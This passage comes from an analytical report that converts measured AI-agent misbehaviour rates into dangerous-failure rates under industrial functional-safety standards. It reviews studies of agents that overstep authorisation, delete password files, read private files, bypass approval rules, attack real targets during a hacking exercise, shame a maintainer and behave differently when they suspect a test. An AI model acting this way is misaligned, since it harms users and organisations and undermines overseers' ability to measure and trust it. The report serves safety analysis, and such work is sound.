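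Marszal concedes that the limit is "really pessimistic" for conventional equipment. If every control loop failed at that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, and most plants do not. His first argument for the limit is that records of component failures miss part of the risk, because companies often change ordinary control loops without a formal review and an operator can switch a loop to manual and leave it there. His second is that the limit is also the upper boundary of SIL 1 on the hourly scale, so anyone who claims a lower failure rate for a controller is in effect claiming a SIL 1 safety function and should have to build it as one. The first argument applies at least as strongly to agents, since a developer can change an agent's behaviour by editing a few lines of its instructions.

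A second limit applies when an ordinary control system serves as a protection layer. Clause 9.4.2 of the 2003 edition limits the credit to less than a tenfold reduction in risk, and clause 9.4.3 requires anyone who claims more than tenfold to design the system to the standard. Suppose a plant uses an agent to watch the pressure and alert an operator, and tests show that the two together miss 1 per cent of dangerous rises. The analysis must still assume they miss about 10 per cent. If the same agent also controls the valve, the simplest form of LOPA gives it no credit for catching its own errors.

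### One per cent per demand and one per cent per task

A failure rate of 1 per cent can be acceptable or far too high, depending on how often the system acts. A shutdown function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 per cent of demands has a PFD of 0.01, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and plants rely on functions of this quality.

If the agent that controls the vessel makes an error in 1 per cent of its 200 daily tasks, it makes two errors a day, or about 0.08 an hour. The SIL 1 limit for a function in continuous use is 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. If every error were dangerous, the agent's failure rate would be about 8,000 times the limit. If only one error in 1,000 were dangerous, the rate would still be about eight times the limit.

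The difference comes entirely from the number of opportunities to fail, which is one a year for the shutdown function and 73,000 a year for the agent. Goldman and Tsotsos find the same problem in computer vision, where leading image classifiers get about 1 per cent of pictures wrong on a standard test, even when allowed five answers per picture. A self-driving car that relied on such a classifier would misread many images, though other parts of the car might catch some of these mistakes.

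The PFD column is for a function that waits for a rare event, so looking up a violation rate of 1 per cent there does not show that an agent has reached SIL 1. Even if the agent's only job were to trip the shutdown, its violation rate would be the wrong figure to look up.

### An overworked shutdown system

An agent that often makes hazardous errors uses up its own budget and can also invalidate the figure for the shutdown system. That figure, a PFD of 0.001, depends on how often engineers test the system and on the assumption that demands are rare.

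Suppose the shutdown valve develops a silent fault once in 500 years on average, and engineers test it every year. The chance that the valve has already failed is close to zero just after a test and rises to about 1 in 500 just before the next one. The average over the year is 1 in 1,000, which gives the PFD of 0.001. The PFD of a simple system like this is about half the rate of silent faults multiplied by the time between tests.

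If a demand occurs only once in ten years, a yearly test will nearly always reveal a silent fault before the next demand. But suppose the agent violates its instructions in 1 per cent of its 73,000 yearly tasks, and one violation in 100 sends the pressure too high. The shutdown system then faces 7.3 demands a year, or about one every seven weeks. At that rate, most silent faults will still be undetected when the next demand occurs, and each of those faults will result in an overpressure.

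The simple formula no longer works at this rate. Multiplying 7.3 by 0.001 gives one overpressure in 137 years, but the valve fails only once in 500 years. Overpressures therefore happen almost as often as the valve develops faults, which is nearly once in 500 years. With people present a tenth of the time, that comes to almost one fatal accident in 5,000 years, nearly twenty times the target.

Because the system is now in high-demand use, engineers have to judge it by its PFH. One fault in 500 years is 2.3 × 10^-7 per hour, in the SIL 2 band. To meet the target, the valve could develop a silent fault only once in 10,000 years, or 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour, at the strict end of SIL 3. More frequent testing would help only if the tests came much more often than the demands. IEC lets engineers count neither the test interval nor the demand rate when they set a SIL on the hourly scale.

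At 73,000 tasks a year and with no other demands on it, the shutdown system no longer counts as low-demand once the agent makes more than 14 hazardous errors per million tasks. If the agent's violation rate is 1 per cent, this happens when more than one violation in 730 is hazardous.

IEC 61511 also requires companies to compare the number of demands that actually occur with the number assumed in the risk analysis. For an agent with a budget of 0.1 demands a year, one trip of the shutdown system in the first year would be weak evidence against the assumed rate, since it would happen by chance about one time in ten. Two trips would happen by chance less than one time in 100 if they were independent, so the company should then doubt the assumed rate. The company should not treat those trips as proof that the protection works, because the risk analysis depended on trips being rare.

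### A number is not enough for a SIL

If an agent did 200 tasks a day and made one dangerous error per million tasks, its failure rate would be about 8 × 10^-6 per hour. That rate is within the SIL 1 band, but the agent would still not be a SIL 1 system.

One reason is that a SIL applies to a complete safety function. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes such a function as a chain of sensor, logic and final element, such as a pressure gauge, a programmable controller and a valve. If the whole chain may fail on at most 10 in 1,000 demands, and the gauge and valve together fail on 6, the controller may fail on at most 4. A model replacing the controller would have to meet that lower limit, and its developer could not call the model alone "SIL 2". Zhao argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system, including its backups and human oversight,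 which tests of a model alone do not capture.

The figures are also a poor measure of design faults. IEC 61511 uses numbers so that engineers can compare designs against an objective target, but IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only by judgement. The standards therefore add requirements for how people specify, build, check and change the system. Assessors check that the design has enough redundancy, that the staff are competent, and that someone outside the design team has reviewed the work. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows a company to claim that a function has achieved its target failure rate if it has met all the standard's requirements. A low error count in tests would meet only some of them.

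## What the studies of agent misbehaviour measured

The agent that controlled the pressure vessel could make about 1.4 hazardous errors per million tasks. Researchers who tested agents on office work, errands and coding in 2026 found violation rates between 0.2 and 27.7 per cent. The lowest and highest rates both come from a single study of coding agents, so agents can differ that much even on the same tasks. Results from different studies are harder to compare because researchers define violations and choose test situations differently.

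### Tests with a known number of runs

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has authorised. They began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. For each, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions went beyond the instruction. They then varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to produce a set of 286 tasks called AuthorizationBench.

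In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. One agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, which it was not authorised to do, and then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment with simulated email, files and other services. Nothing in the sandbox stopped the agent from taking the forbidden action, and the agent could always finish its task without it. The results therefore describe how agents behave when no other safeguard is present. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, but never warned the agent unprompted.

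Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, which these studies call harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 1,315 runs, or 19.2 per cent. The lowest rate was 10.5 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 per cent, for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In this test, completion and violation rates were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations, so more capable agents were not safer. GLM 5.3 completed about 95 per cent of its tasks, as many as Claude Sonnet 5, but had the highest violation rate of the four models. Some agents committed violations without finishing the task. When a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

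*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 everyday tasks designed to resemble what people ask of personal assistants, drawing on over 10 million real requests. The agent begins with a cluttered folder in which some files are outdated or contradict each other. To pass, it must meet every correctness and safety requirement. Of the 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five scaffolds, 17.1 per cent failed at least one safety requirement. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 4,560 (11.2 per cent) failed on safety. These failures are the most worrying for a company that checks only whether the work is correct, because it would accept them.

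An earlier version of the results, which covered 12 models, had lower figures. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports safety failures in 9.9 per cent of otherwise correct runs (2,589 of 26,151) and 15.7 per cent of all 53,100 runs. The seven models that Koc and colleagues added by December failed a safety requirement in 19.3 per cent of their attempts. This raised the average even though none of the original agents had become worse, so the average depends as much on which models are included as on how agents behave in general.

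Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied coding agents that do more than a user asked. In one of their 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds temporary files, project files and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the temporary files and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding products tested deleted the passwords. Qu and colleagues counted a run as overeager if, without authorisation, the agent changed something or read a file on a list of sensitive files. Across about 7,500 runs with 15 combinations of product and model, the average rate of overeager runs was 10.8 per cent.

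### What changes the rate

The highest and lowest rates of overstepping in the study by Qu and colleagues depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and in 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, though Qu and colleagues left out the OpenHands runs that timed out.

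A company cannot rely on choosing OpenHands to lower the rate, because OpenHands had almost no advantage when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Its rate was 18.1 per cent, against 19.6 and 19.7 for the other two scaffolds. In ShellBench, too, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. Model averages ranged from 9.4 to 26.1 per cent, and scaffold averages only from 16.1 to 18.1. The large effect described above probably came from how OpenHands asked for permission in that set-up. A measured rate therefore applies only to one model in one scaffold with one configuration, and a company that changes any of them needs a new measurement.

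Stating the limits of a task can greatly reduce how often an agent oversteps them. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request stated what the user consented to. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1 per cent) without it. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9 per cent with the statement and 15.8 per cent without it. The benefit is probably smaller in general, because the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in a larger set of scenarios, where the researchers also varied the wording, the files and the traps. Results on the small set also varied between rounds. One model's rate without the statement was 21.1 per cent in one round and 6.6 per cent in another.

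More reasoning did not reliably help. In AuthorizationBench, the overall rate was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5 worsened from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two kinds of pressure, using 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks. In one task of each pair, a third party had planted text that ordered the agent to overstep or gave it a forged permission. In the other, the pressure was ordinary, such as a vague instruction or a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs with planted text and 23.5 per cent with ordinary pressure, and all four models showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models heavily to resist planted commands, though the study did not test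 this. A bank or plant that screened out every attack would still face most of these violations.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing committed violations in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for those that did not. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, scaffold, effort and type of work. This does not prove that asking prevents violations, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easy to see. In 214 of the 313 violating runs in which the agent asked the user something, it did not ask until after the first violation. Asking then may limit the damage but cannot prevent that violation.

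Finally, Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and scaffold, giving 720 pairs of agent and task. In 175 pairs, or 24.3 per cent, the agent overstepped at least once in the three runs. If each run had carried an independent 19 per cent chance of a violation, nearly half the pairs would have had at least one. The violations must therefore have been concentrated in certain pairs, with the same agent tending to overstep again on the same task, as happens with systematic failures. Few pairs would then have a violation rate near the 19.2 per cent average, and a company whose work consists mainly of the difficult tasks will see a much higher rate.

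### What the graders counted

ShellBench counts some omissions as safety failures, along with forbidden actions. The requirement that agents failed most often was that a plan for a parent's schedule cover a child's school pickup, with a backup. Agents failed it in 646 of 846 attempts, in many cases perhaps by not mentioning it. On the tasks that Koc and colleagues chose for release, an agent could fail five of the ten most frequently failed requirements by leaving something out. Omissions matter most in a protection function and forbidden actions in a controller, so a single rate that combines them is hard to use in a safety analysis.

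Agents also often failed a requirement that is closer to a bank's concerns. In a freight-invoice task, 340 of 846 attempts recommended paying an invoice twice, paying a wrong total, or releasing June charges in May. These were recommendations in a simulation, so nobody lost money, and in practice a clerk might have caught them. Koc and colleagues did not score how severe each failure was or how likely it was to cause harm.

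ShellBench's failure rates include 940 attempts in which the agent failed every requirement on its task. The researchers treat this as a sign that the agent left no usable work behind. Excluding those attempts lowers the failure rate of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from 20.6 to 15.8 per cent. However, ShellBench also counts tasks with no safety requirements as passes, which lowers the rates.

AuthorizationBench counts violations more narrowly. It records one only if the agent takes an action on that task's list, so it misses unforeseen kinds of overstepping. Qu and colleagues also had to define the forbidden actions before each run, so their count could miss them too. Both studies may therefore understate how often agents overstepped in the situations they tested.

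The grading also introduces error. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on violations in 97. In one disagreement, a performer had told an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. The human marked the extra details as unauthorised and the model did not. Reasonable people could disagree about this case, so some of this error would remain with any grader.

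Qu and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a language model to detect violations. People who re-examined 50 runs found that the rules had missed no violations, but that about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which the researchers can repair.

ShellBench's verdicts on safety are less certain. Human annotators confirmed 81 of the 84 safety passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 safety failures. If that pattern held across all the verdicts, a substantial share of the 17.1 per cent would be false alarms, although 17 verdicts are too few to estimate that share. EconoTimes reports that six of 40 unchanged submissions received both a pass and a fail when graded repeatedly.

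Errors of this size don't change the broad finding that agents often overstep. But a grader that mislabels 3 runs in 100 cannot confirm that an agent meets the budget for the pressure vessel, which is a rate of about one in a million.

### Tests built to tempt

None of these tests used a random sample of the work that people give to agents. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a scripted careless agent would fall into more of its traps than a scripted cautious one. This makes sense for comparing agents, since a scenario in which no agent can go wrong can't show which is more careful. But it removes the harmless requests that may make up most of a programmer's day. Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, and gave every task a source of pressure. ShellBench is the closest to everyday work because its tasks follow patterns in real requests, but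 it still fills the folders with misleading records.

The measured rate of misbehaviour tends to rise when researchers search harder for it. *SNARE* (2026) used a program to generate scenarios that would draw out overeager behaviour, and coding agents overstepped on 19.5 per cent of harmless requests. That is nearly twice the average that Qu and colleagues found for the same kind of behaviour. *SNARE* covered 10,000 runs by four agents with five models, so different models may account for part of the gap.

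At least one realistic test found no unprompted scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of users or developers. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own research code, with opportunities to pursue aims of their own. Some models did scheme or attempt sabotage when the researchers gave them a hidden goal or a prompt that encouraged them to act more independently. The models rarely showed signs of recognising the test, which makes the result more credible.

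This finding is compatible with violation rates of 10 or 20 per cent. An agent that deletes a password file while tidying a folder has misjudged what the user wanted but, as far as anyone can tell, has no hidden aim. An agent's reason for closing an outlet valve does not affect the pressure in the vessel, but it does matter for the choice of safeguards, because a supervisor can more easily catch an agent that blunders openly than one that conceals what it is doing.

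### Reports from real use

People who use agents at work report many failures, but their reports do not give a failure rate per task. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside words for deception or alarm and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A language model discarded all but 183,420 as irrelevant. A stronger model scored the rest out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, such as openly disregarding a user's intentions. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents scored 5 or more.

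Most of the incidents were minor or only partly documented, and 516 of them scored 5. In the most serious incident, which scored 8, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a change that an agent had proposed. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that shamed him by name.

Dividing the 698 incidents by the 183,420 posts gives 0.38 per cent, but this is not a violation rate, because the posts were only those that seemed to describe misbehaviour. The many tasks on which an agent did as it was told are missing, since people rarely post about them. If users had posted another 100,000 false alarms that passed the first screening, the percentage would have fallen without any change in how agents behaved. The 698 also exclude incidents that nobody noticed or that the user did not post on X with a screenshot or link.

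Calculating a true rate would require the number of tasks that agents carried out for these users and the chance that a user who saw an incident would post about it. If agents carried out a billion tasks and users posted one incident in 1,000, the 698 posted incidents would represent 698,000, a rate of 0.07 per cent. With 100 million tasks and one incident in 10,000 posted, the rate would be 7 per cent, and the data fit both sets of assumptions equally well.

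The trend over time is more informative. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject probably does not explain the whole rise. But people may have given agents far more work. If the number of tasks had grown fivefold over the same months, the number of incidents per task would not have risen.

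*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts, has the same limitation. It collected 163,487 posts from eight communities that discuss AI agents and related tools, and found 4,367 that described an agent failing to handle a task as its user expected. These posts described 6,623 failures. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 per cent of these failures, went beyond the task in 7.5 per cent, took a consequential step without asking in 4.2 per cent, and bypassed a security control in 1.3 per cent. The most common failure, at 15.4 per cent, was that the agent kept running without making progress.

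These percentages are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents fail. For example, 13 per cent of complaints were about agents ignoring their instructions, which does not mean that agents do so in 13 per cent of tasks. Mittal and colleagues make the same point and used Reddit only to find out what kinds of failure occur.

To learn how common each kind is, they surveyed 73 experienced users and described several failures to each of them. Of the 17 people they asked about security controls, five had seen an agent bypass one. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. Voluntary reports therefore probably miss many of the failures that would matter most in a plant or a bank. The survey itself gives only the share of people who have ever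 met a failure, which rises with the amount of work they delegate.

Public incident databases contain more serious cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two of them. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It had inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours for people who had never used the agent. When the researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that they missed more than 200 in all.

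Measuring how often agents misbehave in real use would require the logs of developers and of companies that deploy agents, because those logs record uneventful tasks as well as failures.

### The measurements side by side

| Study | Setting | What counts as a violation | Denominator | Rate | Situations chosen to tempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated personal and professional tasks | An action listed as beyond the user's authorisation | 6,864 runs | 19.2% (10.5% to 26.6%) | Yes, modelled on past incidents |
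| Koc and colleagues | Simulated everyday tasks | Failing any safety requirement, including by omission | 84,600 attempts | 17.1% | Partly, through misleading files |
| Koc and colleagues | Same tasks, otherwise correct work only | Same | 40,871 attempts | 11.2% | Partly |
| Qu and colleagues | Coding requests | An unauthorised change, or reading a sensitive file | About 7,500 runs | 10.8% (0.2% to 27.7%) | Yes, every scenario has traps |
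| *SNARE* | Coding requests | Unauthorised actions alongside the task | 10,000 runs | 19.5% | Yes, generated to draw out the behaviour |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Coding in Google's research code | Scheming | Test tasks | None without prompting | Yes, with opportunities to scheme |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Posts on X | Credible evidence of scheming or related behaviour | Unknown number of real tasks | No rate (698 incidents) | No |
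| Mittal and colleagues | Posts on Reddit | A user's report of a failure in delegated work | Unknown number of real tasks | No rate (6,623 reported failures) | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Public incident databases | A documented failure that affected people | Unknown number of real tasks | No rate (695 incidents) | No |

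## Converting a misbehaviour rate into a dangerous failure rate

An engineer cannot compare AuthorizationBench's violation rate of 19.2 per cent directly with the pressure vessel's budget of 0.1 demands a year. The violation rate counts runs in a test, and the budget counts dangerous events in a plant. Converting one into the other takes four numbers:

dangerous events per year = tasks per year × violation rate in that role × share of violations that are hazardous there × share not caught before taking effect.

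For the vessel, a dangerous event is a demand on the shutdown system. A violation is hazardous if it would raise the pressure enough to require a shutdown if nothing stopped it. The last factor covers anything that stops an action before it reaches the valve, such as an operator who refuses to approve it. This factor excludes the shutdown system because the budget of 0.1 already allows for it.

Only the number of tasks is easy to find, since a company can count them in its logs. Researchers have measured violation rates, but in simulations and mostly on tasks chosen to provoke violations. Nobody has measured what share of violations would be hazardous in a plant or a bank, so that figure is a guess until engineers work through the possible violations for a particular valve or account. The share that goes uncaught depends on the approvals and limits around the agent.

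The formula omits hazardous errors that break no instruction, so it underestimates the total dangerous failure rate. Those errors need a separate term. The formula does not apply to an agent that serves as a protection function.

### Correcting for tests built to tempt

Real work contains fewer traps than the tests. Suppose that 5 per cent of the vessel agent's tasks resemble those in AuthorizationBench and that the agent oversteps in 19.2 per cent of them. Suppose it oversteps in only 0.1 per cent of the rest. The overall violation rate is then

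0.05 × 19.2% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%.

At 73,000 tasks a year, that makes about 770 violations. If 1 per cent of them are hazardous and no safeguard catches them, the agent causes about 7.7 dangerous events a year, 77 times the budget. Without the correction, the estimate would be 140 events a year, about 18 times as high. The correction depends on two invented numbers, the 5 per cent and the 0.1 per cent.

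A developer with access to real requests could measure the overall rate without inventing either number. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After each release, the researchers compared the forecast with the rate in real traffic.

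The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, too low by a factor of 21, since the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. For misbehaviours that had changed little since the previous model, assuming no change was usually more accurate than their forecast.

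The same study tested how well prompts chosen to provoke misbehaviour predict what happens in real use. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, OpenAI's set of such prompts correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 7 of 13 cases, little better than chance, while the simulation was right in 12. This is a reason to distrust any fixed multiplier between misbehaviour rates on such prompts and rates in real use, including the factor of 18 above.

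The method can detect rates as low as the vessel needs. If 1 per cent of violations are hazardous and none are caught, the budget allows an overall violation rate of about 14 per 100,000 tasks, which lies between the forecast and actual rates in the worst case above. However, the main study covered single replies in ordinary chat and excluded OpenAI's coding agent. Simulating an agent is harder because the results of its actions depend on the state of outside systems, though early attempts with agents inside OpenAI were promising. A plant would also need records of similar work, which it won't have before it first uses an agent.

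### Which input matters most

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others at the values in the example, which gave 7.7 events a year.

| Input | Value in example | Range tried | Events a year | Evidence for the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 73,000 | 7,300 to 730,000 | 0.77 to 77 | The company's logs |
| Share of tasks that tempt | 5% | 1% to 20% | 2.1 to 29 | None |
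| Violation rate in those tasks | 19.2% | 10.5% to 26.6% | 4.5 to 10.4 | Measured in simulation |
| Violation rate in other tasks | 0.1% | 0 to 1% | 7.0 to 13.9 | None |
| Share of violations that are hazardous | 1% | 0.01% to 10% | 0.08 to 77 | None |
| Share not caught | 100% | 10% to 100% | 0.77 to 7.7 | Depends on the safeguards |

The hazardous share matters most because its plausible range is so wide. It is also the only input that can bring the result within the budget when varied alone over its range. The violation rate in tempting tasks, which researchers have worked hardest to measure, matters much less. Replacing the worst combination of model and scaffold in AuthorizationBench with the best would reduce dangerous events from 10.4 to 4.5 a year, which is worth doing but still leaves the total at 45 times the budget.

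Changing two of the guesses together moves the answer much further. If 1 per cent of tasks are tempting and one violation in 10,000 is hazardous, the agent would cause a dangerous event about once in 47 years, well within the budget. If 20 per cent of tasks are tempting and one violation in ten is hazardous, it would cause 286 a year. Both cases are consistent with the published measurements, so a safety analysis that reported only the middle figure of 7.7 would overstate how much is known.

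The budget may be easier to judge as a count, because few people have an intuition about a rate of 0.014 per cent. If 1 per cent of violations are hazardous, a budget of 0.1 hazardous events a year allows ten violations a year in 73,000 tasks. An agent that behaved perfectly on ordinary work but overstepped in 19.2 per cent of tempting tasks would reach that limit after 52 tempting tasks, or one a week. An operator who knows the plant could say whether tempting tasks are that rare.

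Multiplying the factors also assumes that a violation is equally likely to be hazardous in every task. In a plant, an agent may be more likely to break a rule when doing so is more dangerous, such as during a hurried restart after maintenance, when a shortcut saves time and the pressure is changing. A company that estimated the hazardous share from its routine tasks would then underestimate it. It would get a better estimate by calculating dangerous events separately for routine running, start-up and maintenance, and adding the results.

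### Frequency and severity

The hazardous share is based on only two grades of violation. Rabanser and colleagues use three, and they score the frequency and severity of violations separately. Their compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. In each task with a violation, a language model grades the severity, and the worst violation gets a weight of 0.25 if it is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Risk is the violation rate multiplied by the average weight, and the agent's safety score is one minus that risk.

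An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 4 per cent of its tasks has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.01. An agent that commits a high-severity breach in 1 per cent of its tasks has the same risk, and both score 0.99. Treating four minor breaches as equal to one severe breach may be reasonable for a shop that gives refunds, but not for a pressure vessel, where no number of badly labelled files is as bad as one burst. For a safety analysis, the useful output is the separate rate for each severity grade.

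Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They measured safety in simulated airline customer service, with rules on unauthorised changes, correct payment amounts, identity checks and customers who try to get round the airline's policy. Recent models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which is discouraging for a bank. High-severity breaches were rare, but the test was too small to establish how rare. Each model ran 26 tasks five times, or 130 runs in total, so a severe breach that occurred once in 1,000 runs would most likely not have appeared in that model's results.

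The overall reliability score is the average of three scores, for consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose safety were a fourth, equally weighted score and an agent scored 0.8 on each of the other three. With perfect safety, its average would be 0.85. If it caused a catastrophe in one task out of 100, its safety score would fall to 0.99 and its average to 0.8475. At 73,000 tasks a year, the agent would cause 730 catastrophes, but its average would fall by only 0.0025.

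### When more is at stake

If agents were more careful when a mistake would do more damage, fewer of their violations would be hazardous than a list of possible violations suggests. Zhang and colleagues used 91 pairs of tasks to test whether agents take this extra care. Both tasks in a pair had the same kind of setting and the same pressure to overstep, but only one task's forbidden action would directly cause harm, such as a financial loss, a privacy breach or a risk of injury.

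The agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs with direct harm and 20.8 per cent of runs without it. The difference could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues treated each pair of scenarios as one observation, and on that basis a difference this large would arise about 12 per cent of the time even if stakes had no effect. Counting every run as independent gives p = 0.002, but that overstates the evidence, because each pair went through the same 24 combinations of model, effort and scaffold, and runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear difference, overstepping in 17.9 per cent of runs with direct harm and 24.4 per cent without.

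Even if the overall difference is real, it is too small to make the vessel much safer. A reduction of about 14 per cent would lower 7.7 events a year to 6.6. The pairs are therefore good evidence against relying on an agent to become many times more careful when harm is possible.

These results are weaker evidence about how agents behave when the stakes are very high. Zhang and colleagues recorded harm as present or absent, so a leaked address and a serious injury could fall in the same category. The accounts and records were simulated, and the tasks lasted at most about five minutes. An agent might behave differently if every page of a plant's documents carried a warning that an error could kill someone.

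The benchmark cannot supply the hazardous share either, because its figure mostly reflects the researchers' choice of tasks. They built 65 per cent of the tasks so that the forbidden action caused direct harm, and about 63 per cent of the violations occurred in those tasks. Using that 63 per cent in the formula would give 488 dangerous events a year.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, involved real harm. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

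Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. The model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. How often a model attacks during a hacking task is a poor guide to how often an agent would misuse a valve. Still, the experiments suggest that an agent can have the information that an action is harmful, and state it when asked, yet take the action anyway.

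### Agents that recognise a test

In the re-created exercise, Mythos 5 also often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but the reasons it gave were invalid. Models are increasingly alert to the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of the later model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

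A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent figure may overstate how many results were wrong. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators looked for an effect on behaviour using tools that read the model's internal activity. They found signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published almost nothing on whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a measured violation rate for test awareness.

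Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, quick experiment that took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent.

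Awareness of being tested can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models whose outputs most often gave a wrong purpose for the test. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might proceed despite a warning that it would have heeded in real work.

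Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a false purpose made their results worse. This may also explain the drop that peralice found, since the added line included a purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

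The error can therefore go either way, and its direction may differ between models and between tests. If the measured rate were off by a factor of five, about the size of the change in Fable 5.2, the vessel's true rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 39 events a year, rather than 7.7. Even 1.5 exceeds the budget, so test awareness would not change the conclusion in this example. It could easily change the conclusion for an agent whose measured rate was just within its budget.

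Adding realistic detail to a test helps only until models learn to spot it. Starting from real requests avoids much of the problem. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of test awareness about as often in their simulated conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is particularly important in a plant, where an agent that mistakes a live control system for a simulation could do the same damage as one with no concern for safety.

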